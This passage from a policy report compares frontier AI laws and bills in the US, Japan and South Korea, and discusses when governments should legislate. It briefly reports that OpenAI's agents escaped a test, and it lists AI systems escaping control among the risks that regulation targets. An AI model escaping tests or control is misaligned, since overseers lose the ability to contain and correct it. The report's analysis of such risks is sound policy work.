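Illinois followed with S.B. 315 in 2026. The table compares the state laws with the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026 that borrowed heavily from them.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois S.B. 315 | Federal draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
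| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Compulsory | Compulsory every six months |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation for each day |

The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the federal penalty may turn out to be milder than the state penalties, because the state laws don't clearly limit how many violations a court can count in one day. The federal penalty looks much harsher because a breach lasting 90 days could cost $90 million.

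### The White House: against state laws, and blocking models without a statute

President Trump's second administration began by trying to stop states from regulating AI. In summer 2025, its allies in Congress attached a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. They shortened it to five years to seek a compromise, but the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The administration turned to its own powers to discourage state AI laws. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened further limits on funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws, according to CSIS. Illinois passed its law despite these efforts.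 An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Only Congress can override one, unless a court finds that it conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without help, and the administration began to worry about what such models could do. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said officials were studying an order that would require developers to prove models safe before release. On 2 June Trump issued a much weaker order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury and the departments responsible for defence and homeland security 60 days to act on the secure deployment of frontier models, but let companies choose whether to submit their models. The order, as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s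 AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later, the government used export controls to bar anyone who was not a US citizen from using Mythos or Fable, another Anthropic model. It also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

A statutory principle can be hard to interpret, but companies can read it and ask a court whether a regulator has applied it properly. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* complains that the administration has regularly prevented releases on "unspecified criteria". A developer in that position can't tell what would satisfy the government, and the public can't tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous. The administration considered California's disclosure law too onerous, but its own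 interventions are in some ways harder for companies to plan around.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a safety accord, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). On 3 December the White House task force overseeing the accord gave each company until the end of the month to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines for control standards and reviews by company boards follow in January.

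These dates make the promises easier to check, but a company that misses one faces no penalty. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding". The accord does include an outside auditor, a provision that California's legislature considered and dropped.

The federal testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), could give this system some independence. But the White House recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). If politically appointed staff can influence the tests, a developer or a foreign government has less reason to trust the results.

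### The bills in Congress

The Great American AI Act was the first serious bipartisan attempt to combine safety duties with an override of state law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. Large developers would write their own frameworks, as in California, but licensed private auditors would judge whether their efforts to reduce risk were adequate. *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines acceptable mitigation with reference to a model's anticipated benefits, which would give the auditors considerable discretion.

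Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, just after news that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test. The bill set out a single national standard. By December Trahan had revised it without Obernolte's formal support.

In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating an AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators disagreed over who should run the safety tests and had not published a text by mid-September.

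Two more bills appeared in the autumn. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a full draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two bills with the revised FRONTIER Act.

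| Proposal | Safety standard | Who tests or audits | Power to stop a release | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Developer's own framework, which auditors check for adequacy | Licensed private auditors | Attorneys general can ask a court for an order | Blocks laws on model development for three years |
| Senate talks (September) | A general duty of care | Under dispute | Yes, subject to challenge in court | Overrides them |
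| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal standard | Independent organisations | Yes | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR Act | Conditions for a licence | Independent organisations | No release without approval | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The government's own standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes | Leaves stronger laws in place |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It would cover models that a company uses only internally and make developers liable when a model harms outsiders by doing something nobody intended. CAISSI could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require people to keep meaningful oversight of the work. In effect, it could ban AI research that runs without humans.

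The drawback is that most of the Act would start 18 months after it passed, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. If Congress passed it in June 2027, developers would not have to meet most of its requirements until the end of 2028.

### Who should set the standard, and for whom

Outside Congress, several proposals try to repair particular weaknesses in the state laws. ARI's framework, published in August 2026, is aimed at the freedom that SB 53 leaves to companies. Developers would still write their frameworks, but a federal regulator would set the minimum that each had to meet. The frameworks would cover five risks:

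- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- cyberattacks
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- models that act against people's intentions or escape control

The regulator would update the minimum on a fixed cycle, using the best practice it found in the industry, and could never lower the required margin of safety. If one developer proved that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could make it compulsory for all of them. That is close to the gradual move from principles to rules that Schuett and colleagues recommend. One side effect is that the developer would raise its own future obligations as well as its rivals'.

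Government examiners would do all the checking at first. Private auditors could later take over part of the work, but only in fields where the regulator had certified that there were enough competent auditors. Developers' fees would pass through a fund that the regulator controlled, so that auditors did not depend directly on the companies they examined. This is a sensible response to what went wrong with credit ratings before 2008. Only officials would judge whether a framework was adequate. In an emergency, a senior official could halt a model for 72 hours, after which the order would lapse unless the government had asked a court to extend it.

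ARI also wants companies to report how far they have automated their own research. They would file figures every quarter, such as the share of computing power used for work done without people, and report any major change within four business days. American companies already report their finances to investors similarly. The regulator needs this information because its cycle of standards works only if models don't improve much faster than the cycle repeats.

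Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but proposed slowing that improvement directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

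Once the law had defined "much stronger", an inspector could enforce the waiting period just by checking dates. The SAFE AI Act would instead give officials a broad power and let them choose the limit. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture". That suspicion is reasonable when the head of a leading company drafts the rules for its industry, but it is less persuasive against the waiting period, which would slow the companies with the strongest models first, including Anthropic.

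Another proposal would change which companies a law covers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who also designed the system of optional private regulators, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should regulate the developer as a whole. It would cover a company based on something like its total spending on AI research, whatever the size of any single model. Bank regulators similarly supervise a bank's management and controls instead of approving each loan. The approach suits risks that arise inside a company, such as theft of model weights or an internal agent that escapes the company's control, because these depend on how the whole company operates.

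The choice of threshold can determine which developers a law leaves out. Suppose there are two developers, and a law based on spending would start at $1 billion a year.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 9 × 10²⁵ operations | 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations |
| Yearly spending on AI research and training | $3 billion | $80 million |
| Covered by SB 53? | No | Yes |
| Covered by a law based on spending? | Yes | No |
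| Covered by ARI's framework, which requires 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of training costs? | No | No |

Company A is probably the greater concern, since it has the staff and equipment to run many experiments and may get more from each operation. A law based on spending would cover it but miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model, which was part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047. A regulator could cover both companies by applying the law to any company that meets either test. The sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act had already moved towards Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea by tying coverage to investment in AI research, as one of them explains in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

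### Should federal law override the states?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. This is called preemption. The first argument for using it on frontier AI is that complying with different laws in different states is costly. Scott Peters, a Democrat who supported the original FRONTIER Act, wanted uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

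So far the patchwork consists of three similar state laws. A developer meets their strictest audit and reporting requirements if it hires an auditor and reports every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in imminent danger. That is a modest cost for a company with revenue above $500 million. The problem would become serious if states imposed conflicting duties, for example if one required a company to publish test results that another required it to keep secret. The argument about the patchwork is therefore mostly about laws that states might pass later.

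The need for expertise is a better reason for a national law. Judging whether a model gives real help with a nerve agent may take classified knowledge and specialists that no state attorney general has. That supports federal testing, and perhaps letting only the federal government decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, but it isn't a reason for New York to stop collecting incident reports.

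Supporters of preemption can also point out that California makes policy for people who cannot vote there. A developer is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for each state, so the one it publishes to comply with California law applies in practice to everyone. This objection would be stronger if California had banned a model that people in other states wanted. A duty to publish a document takes little away from them, and they can also read what is published.

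Opponents fear that Congress will replace the state laws with something weaker. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, they asked for a strong federal minimum and warned against giving up good state laws for "weaker federal standards". They also have some reason to worry that a federal law would be slow to update. Three states passed frontier laws in about a year while Congress passed none, so a federal law that turned out badly might stay in force for a long time with no state able to correct it. According to CSIS, the states have also served as test beds. Their most demanding bills failed and their moderate ones became law, and Congress could learn from both.

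To address these concerns, the June draft limited the override to three years and to laws that specifically regulate model development. That would still have blocked much of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The line between development and use is also hard to draw. Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a state chatbot law, which would probably survive if it governs how a company offers a chatbot to the public, but might not if complying means changing how the company trains or tests the model.

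Safety advocates objected to the draft for different reasons. One group said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called it the best attempt yet at a federal framework but argued that Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

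Congress could also pass a national law without fully overriding state law. Suppose it adopted California's deadlines for reporting incidents. Under the June draft, New York probably could not enforce its 72-hour deadline for three years. Under ARI's framework, a federal report would also satisfy California, because the federal duty would be at least as protective, but New York's shorter deadline would still apply. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", so New York could keep its deadline and California could shorten its own. ARI's version is the most attractive of the three because it removes the duplication that companies complain about and keeps the stricter protections. But someone would have to decide whether two differently worded duties were equivalent,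 and companies would probably take that question to court.

The June draft's ban on state laws would end after three years. In ARI's framework, the federal safety regime itself would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would leave only the state laws. If Congress does override the states, the starting dates will be just as important as the expiry dates. A law that cancelled state duties at once but delayed its own by 18 months would leave developers with fewer obligations during that gap than they have now.

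Preemption has lost support as incidents have accumulated. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared in December would override stronger state laws, a change they call remarkable. None is close to passing, and any that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won the midterm elections and will then control Congress, but they will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to make a bill law. New York's Act takes effect two days before the new Congress meets.

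## Japan and South Korea: framework statutes that rely on guidance

Japan and South Korea have each passed a national statute on AI, which the US Congress has not done. Both are framework statutes that leave most of the detail to later plans, decrees and guidelines. Japan's law, passed in May 2025, contains no penalties. South Korea's, which took effect on 22 January 2026, allows fines, but the government postponed nearly all of them for at least a year, and by December employers wanted a longer delay.

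### Japan: a law to promote AI

In early 2024 the Japanese government leaned towards strong regulation of AI, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, but the law parliament approved the following year mainly encourages AI. The government's English outline, on the official site Japanese Law Translation, gives two reasons for the law: Japan "is lagging behind in AI development and use", and many citizens are concerned about the technology.

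Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025) defines AI as technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement. That covers a spam filter as well as a frontier model, and no article sets a computing threshold. Most of the basic principles in Article 3 are about strengthening Japan's position, by keeping its own ability to develop AI, making its AI industries more competitive and leading international cooperation. The one principle that deals with harm requires the government to ensure transparency and take other necessary measures, because people could misuse AI for crime, leak personal information or infringe copyright.

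Under Article 7, any business that develops, provides or uses AI "is to endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries by using AI actively, and "must cooperate" with the measures that national and local governments take under the Act. The first duty is only a duty to try. The duty to cooperate is worded more firmly, but the Act doesn't define cooperation or make any official responsible for deciding whether a company has cooperated. The Act also creates no fines, offences, licences or inspections.

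The government can still investigate and advise. Article 16 requires it to collect information about AI, analyse cases in which misuse has infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance based on what it finds. The Act also created an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every cabinet minister belongs to. The headquarters can ask public bodies for documents and explanations. If it finds this "particularly necessary", it can ask anyone else to cooperate, which would include a frontier developer.

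If a chatbot gave someone in Japan useful instructions for making a nerve agent, the headquarters could ask the developer how it had tested the model. Officials could also study the case and advise the developer to strengthen its safeguards. The developer could decline to answer or to follow the advice. The government could then publicise the refusal, look for another law that applied, or ask parliament for a stronger one.

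Ministers could not make their advice binding, because the Act's only power to make secondary legislation concerns the headquarters. Any new duty on companies would need another vote in parliament.

Under the Act, the government can issue a plan and guidelines. The Cabinet approved the first basic plan in December 2025, and the headquarters adopted guidelines on the proper development and use of AI in the same month. According to the OECD, the plan's principles include promoting innovation while mitigating risks and responding to change with "agile" methods. The plan mostly directs ministries, while the guidelines are also for companies. Article 13 requires the guidelines to follow the intent of international norms. Japan led the work on some of those norms in 2023, when the G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. A frontier developer that already follows the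 G7 code should therefore find little new in the guidelines.

The Act requires the government to examine how the law is working in light of international trends and social change, and to act on the results if it finds this necessary. The clause sets no deadline, so a government that kept postponing the review would probably not breach it. The European Commission, by contrast, must report on the EU AI Act by August 2029.

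Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes the law as a significant shift from Japan's earlier reliance on soft law, meaning guidance and voluntary codes. The form of regulation has changed, since the guidance now has a statutory basis and the prime minister is responsible for the policy, but much less has changed for developers. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for lawyers, notes that the government expects the Act to apply to foreign companies, but that many of its provisions are addressed to national and local governments. Copyright, privacy and criminal law still bind developers.

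This arrangement gave Japan a central body quickly, and companies that want public contracts or official goodwill have a reason to answer that body's questions. It is least effective with foreign developers that have little at stake in Japan and with developers that have something to hide.

### South Korea: three sets of duties

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The Act promotes the AI industry as well as regulating it. Its chapter on developing AI has seventeen articles and its chapter on ethics and trust has ten (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026), but those ten include duties that the Ministry of Science and ICT can enforce.

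| Kind of AI | What falls into it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Products that produce text, images, sound or video | Tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI; label the output |
| High-impact AI | Systems in listed fields that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights | Tell users in advance; manage risks, explain results, protect users, keep records and have people oversee the system |
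| Large-scale advanced AI | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that also meet further tests | Identify, assess and reduce risks; manage safety incidents; send the results to the minister |

The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a single system can fall into more than one row. A hospital tool built on a very large model might have to meet all three sets of duties.

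South Korea's rules on generative AI depend heavily on guidance. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government summary, a chatbot or game can use a logo or pop-up within the service to tell users that it uses AI. If users can download and share a realistic video, the ministry expects a clearer label on the video itself. A company may use an invisible watermark if it also gives at least one written or spoken notice.

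The Act lists ten fields for high-impact AI, and a presidential decree can add more. The list in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), includes drinking water, medical devices, nuclear safety, hiring, loans and the grading of schoolchildren. A company must check before launch whether its product counts as high-impact, and can ask the ministry to confirm.

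When the law took effect, the government thought that no domestic service counted as high-impact AI. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that officials had fully automated systems in mind and thought driverless cars would probably be the first case. The statutory definition doesn't mention full automation. If a bank's AI scored loan applicants and an employee approved each decision, almost always following the score, the bank would have no high-impact duties under the officials' reading, even though loan assessment is on the statutory list and the effect on applicants is plainly significant. In *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (이, 2026), the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook is more cautious and advises companies to look closely at any AI that strongly influences such a decision, even if a person makes it.

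The safety duties in Article 32 matter most for frontier developers. The enforcement decree, which is secondary legislation, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's and ten times the EU's. To be covered, a model must also use state-of-the-art technology and have a potentially broad effect on basic rights. A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have to test it and report serious incidents under EU law, but would have no duties under Article 32. Epoch AI counted three models above 10²⁶ worldwide in May 2026, so the duties reached very few companies. The government can lower the threshold by amending the decree, without a vote in the Assembly.

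Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* sets out what South Korea requires of a covered developer: assess and reduce risks, have a system for managing incidents, and submit the results to the minister. These requirements are principles, and although the ministry has published safety guidelines, a developer still has to judge for itself how much testing is enough, as it does under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. South Korea has no counterpart to the EU code of practice's deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting serious incidents.

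### What one developer would owe each country

A hypothetical American company has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations and offers it as a chatbot. The company has no office in Japan or South Korea, and two million South Koreans use the chatbot every day. In this example, the model also meets South Korea's other tests for advanced AI.

| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must do | Cooperate with government measures | Notify users, label output, appoint a local representative, manage the model's risks and report the results |
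| Who can ask for what | The prime minister's headquarters can ask for cooperation; the government can investigate harms and give advice | The ministry can demand the safety results, investigate, and order the company to correct a breach or suspend the service |
| What follows a refusal | No penalty under the Act | A fine of up to 30 million won, though generally not during the grace period |

The local representative gives South Korean officials a contact in the country. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a representative if it has yearly revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million), revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won, or a million daily users in South Korea. The company here qualifies through its users alone. In September 2025 the ministry expected the rule to apply to OpenAI and Google, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google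 Must Appoint Local Representatives*.

The 30 million won fine is tiny, about $20,000 at the exchange rate the US summary uses. For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, it is 0.003% of revenue, one thousandth of the 3% that the EU can charge for breaches of its model rules. The law firm Cooley's guide, *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026), lists violations that can lead to a fine, including failing to appoint a representative, disobeying a corrective order and refusing an inspection. A developer that does poor safety testing would normally get a corrective order first and a fine only if it ignored that order.

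The suspension order is the ministry's stronger tool, because suspending a service with two million daily users would cost the company far more than $20,000. But the Act's penalty for ignoring the order is the same small fine, so a company could in theory pay it and keep operating. Few companies would want to defy a government so openly in a valuable market, but that commercial reason to comply would matter much less to a company planning to leave.

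### The grace period and the decision due in January

Before the law took effect, the Ministry of Science and ICT promised to impose no fines for at least a year and to help companies in the meantime (*Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, press release, November 2025). The ministry also holds off on investigations during this period, except where AI causes serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations.

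In December 2025 companies asked the ministry to suspend the duties themselves, but it refused (Yoo 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). So since January 2026 a company that hides its use of AI has been breaking the law, even though it probably won't be punished. Keeping the duties in force helps the ministry, because it can tell companies what the law requires now and need not persuade the Assembly to pass anything later. The public benefits less. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government has neutralised its own law by delaying the consequences and narrowing its reach, and quotes official documents that compare the effect to a "regulatory moratorium".

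The government has made rather loose commitments about what comes next. It promised a minimum grace period but no maximum. While the decree was still a draft, the ministry planned to settle the details after consulting those affected, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. The ministry has also begun to rewrite its guidelines on which systems count as high-impact and what their operators must do. The target is January 2027, or the first half of 2027 at the latest, according to *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026), a report in the Seoul daily 서울신문.

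If the grace period ends on 22 January and the new guidelines appear at the end of June, then for five months companies could be fined under criteria that the ministry is still rewriting. The ministry could avoid this by finishing on time, by extending the grace period until the guidelines are ready, or by at first enforcing only the duties that are already clear, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Under the last option, a bank would not have to guess whether its loan software is high-impact.

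On 8 December the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked the government for an extension, one of 169 deregulation proposals it submitted that day. 김 (2026), in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”*, quotes an AI developer who feared building a system to fit provisional criteria and then having to rebuild it. The same report cites a survey in which only 2% of 101 start-ups had a plan and were preparing for the law. The survey came out in January, around the time the law took effect, and the companies have since had most of a year to prepare, so the figure is weaker evidence of how prepared they are now. The government had not announced its decision.

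### Too vague for companies, too weak for critics

Companies' questions to the ministry's help desk show where the law is unclear. By late September, the desk had received 461 questions online, including 212 about notices and labels and 117 about whether a system was high-impact (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, *ETNews*). Much of the confusion comes from the statutory phrase "significant impact". A law professor at Hanyang University told *ETNews* that people could reasonably disagree about what the phrase means, and that a binding law or decree should settle it instead of a ministry notice.

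Because fines are coming, a company that spends money on compliance would want rules firmer than a guideline, which a court need not accept. A more detailed decree would provide them, but it would take longer to correct if the ministry got the definition wrong.

Some of the confusion is about which uses of AI the law covers. In October the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, proposed 19 changes and complained that AI for employees faces the same rules as AI for customers (reported by 박 in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*, 2026). Lee, the lawyer, reads the law more narrowly and says a firm does not become an AI business under the Act just because its staff use AI to summarise documents. Lee adds that the duty to notify users has an exception for internal work. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argued before the law took effect that the law's definitions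 cover ordinary tools and that a computing threshold is a blunt measure. ITIF would prefer regulators to judge how a system performs and require less paperwork.

APC (2025), an international network of digital rights groups, describes how South Korean authorities use AI to monitor older people's health, find people who need welfare and detect fraud. It raises concerns about privacy and consent and calls for safeguards. The Act treats many public decisions of this kind as high-impact but, unlike the EU's, has no article banning any use of AI. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit might learn that AI was involved, and the agency or its supplier might receive a corrective order. The maximum fine would be the same $20,000.

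The complaints from business and civil society are compatible, because a law can be worded broadly enough to worry a start-up without a lawyer while its penalties are too small to concern a large company. Clearer definitions would address only the first complaint.

The government defends the law as a starting point. "It passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going," an official said in January, in remarks that CoinGeek's *South Korea AI Act comes into force with safety measures* quotes from *The Korea Herald*. In November Ha Jung-woo, the vice-chair of the presidential committee on AI strategy, promised to make other ministries' laws consistent with the Act so that companies would know what to expect and the public could feel safe (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*).

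The amendments to the Act so far have mostly aimed to promote AI. Since 21 July 2026, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when buying, and people who struggle to use AI can get support, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). An amendment reported in October requires those who build training data with government money to share it through a public hub (이, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*, 2026).

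*고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026) summarises nine bills that members of the Assembly introduced between 22 June and 3 August. Some would do more to restrain AI, while others would ease the burden on companies, for example by exempting simple photo edits from labelling. One would make model developers responsible for machine-readable marks and the companies that run the services responsible for visible labels, which makes sense because only the developer can build a watermark into the model. A bill from the small Progressive Party would treat AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact.

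Two of the bills directly concern frontier AI. Kim Hyun, of the governing Democratic Party, wants companies to define in advance what an AI agent may do and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Kim Sung-won, of the opposition People Power Party, wants to let the state designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. The law now depends mainly on a computing threshold. His bill would also let officials use their judgement, so the law could cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. As of early August, none of the nine bills had got past the committee stage.

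## How governments time the decision to legislate, and whether reviews work

Governments have to choose when to regulate frontier AI without knowing what the models will be able to do a few years later. David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course fairly easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

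British ministers had the first half of the dilemma in mind in 2024, when they said that AI's risks had to be better understood before they legislated. Open-weight models are the clearest example of the second half, because nobody can recall them after release.

### When waiting a year pays

Waiting a year to legislate is worthwhile if the expected harm from the mistakes it avoids is greater than the harm that an earlier law would have prevented.

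Suppose a law written now has a 0.4 chance of containing a serious design error, such as a threshold that misses the most dangerous models, and that the error would cause 50 units of harm. The numbers are illustrative and the units arbitrary. The expected harm from the error is 0.4 × 50 = 20. If another year of evidence would let the drafters avoid half of that, waiting prevents 10 units of harm. The government should wait if a law passed now would prevent only 6 units of other harm during that year, but it should legislate now if the law would prevent 15.

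Even if a government was right to delay legislation once, a second delay may be a mistake because waiting longer can bring smaller benefits. For example, if each year of evidence halves the remaining expected cost and the first year saves 10 units, the second saves only 5.

| | Saved by waiting | If the yearly harm is 6 | If the yearly harm is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | Wait (gain of 4) | Legislate (waiting would lose 5) |
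| Second year | 5 | Legislate (waiting would lose 1) | Legislate (waiting would lose 10) |

The calculation depends on uncertainty shrinking over time, which may not happen with frontier AI because the models change so quickly. If the chance of a design error is still 0.4 a year later, waiting has brought no benefit and the public has borne a year of avoidable harm.

The harm is also very hard to estimate when the main worry is a rare disaster. Suppose a law would prevent a disaster with a harm of 15,000. If the chance of that disaster is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected harm is 15 and the government should act, but if it is 1 in 2,500, the expected harm is 6 and the government should wait. No evaluator can measure the difference between those two probabilities, so ministers who accept the same reasoning can honestly disagree about whether to act.

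The damage from an error is easier to influence, because it depends on what the law requires. A badly drafted duty to report incidents might waste some staff time and do damage of 5 instead of 50. Waiting a year to improve it would prevent only 1 of that damage, so there is little reason to delay. The damage is also smaller if the law allows someone to correct it quickly. If a regulator could limit the damage from the original error to 20, waiting would prevent 4, and the government should legislate even when the yearly harm is only 6.

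### Six ways to schedule the decision

Governments can set a date for reconsidering a law, wait for an event, or promise to act when they see a need. These approaches differ most in what happens if ministers are busy and do nothing.

| Device | Who uses or proposes it, and when | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-date review | EU: list of high-risk uses and system of supervision, August 2028 | The law stays as it is |
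| Periodic review | EU: whole AI Act, August 2029 and every four years; California: definitions, yearly from January 2027 | The law stays as it is |
| Incident or capability trigger | EU code: a company reassesses its safety framework after a serious incident; EU, California and South Korea: duties start at a computing threshold | The duty starts anyway |
| Sunset clause | US draft bill of June 2026: override of state laws ends after three years; ARI's proposal: federal regime ends after nine | The provision expires |
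| Delayed commencement | New York: duties start in January 2027; EU: high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 | The duty starts on the set date |
| Open promise | Britain: no date for a frontier law; Japan: a review with no deadline | Nothing changes |

South Korea's grace period for fines is a mixture, because it has a minimum length but no set end.

A fixed review date makes it embarrassing to forget the subject, but legislators must choose the date before they know when the evidence will be available. The EU's August 2028 reviews, for example, will now come too early for some of the high-risk rules. With periodic reviews, a question that comes too early in one round can wait for the next, but these reviews cost more, and companies can never be sure that a requirement will last.

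A trigger can respond to events whose timing nobody could predict. An incident trigger works only if someone notices the incident and discloses it, which took almost three months in the Medicare case. It also takes effect only after the harm, a serious drawback if the first incident could be a catastrophe. A capability trigger can take effect earlier, but officials need a measurement that companies can't easily dispute or manipulate. This is one reason legislators have settled for measuring computation instead.

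Governments can respond to incidents without a trigger clause, as Australia did after the Medicare breach, but they may also choose not to legislate, as Britain did that autumn. A trigger clause would make the response depend less on the inclinations of the government in office.

A sunset clause puts the burden on a law's supporters, who must get it renewed. This is useful if legislators suspect the law will soon be obsolete, but it also lets a minority that can block the renewal vote end the law. With delayed commencement, opponents must persuade legislators to change the date. The delay gives companies time to prepare, though those that expect another postponement may spend it lobbying.

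If a government promises to legislate "when needed", ministers are free to use information that nobody could have foreseen when the promise was drafted. But because the promise is open-ended, nobody can show that they have broken it. Critics must first persuade the government that the need exists, as they were already trying to do before it made the promise.

These devices work better in combination. Under ARI's proposal, the American regulator would revisit the computing threshold on a fixed cycle, because developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing. An incident report or a whistleblower could prompt an examination between scheduled reviews, and the regulator could use developers' quarterly figures to judge whether the cycle was too slow. If the government asked a court to extend an emergency order, the order would still lapse unless the court ruled within a fixed period.

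### How far AI moves between reviews

Whether a yearly or four-yearly review is frequent enough depends on how fast the models change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

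At that rate, the horizon doubles 12 ÷ 3.6 = 3.3 times a year, which multiplies it by about 10. The table compares this with the slower trend in METR's first dataset, in which the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

| Interval | What happens at that interval | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
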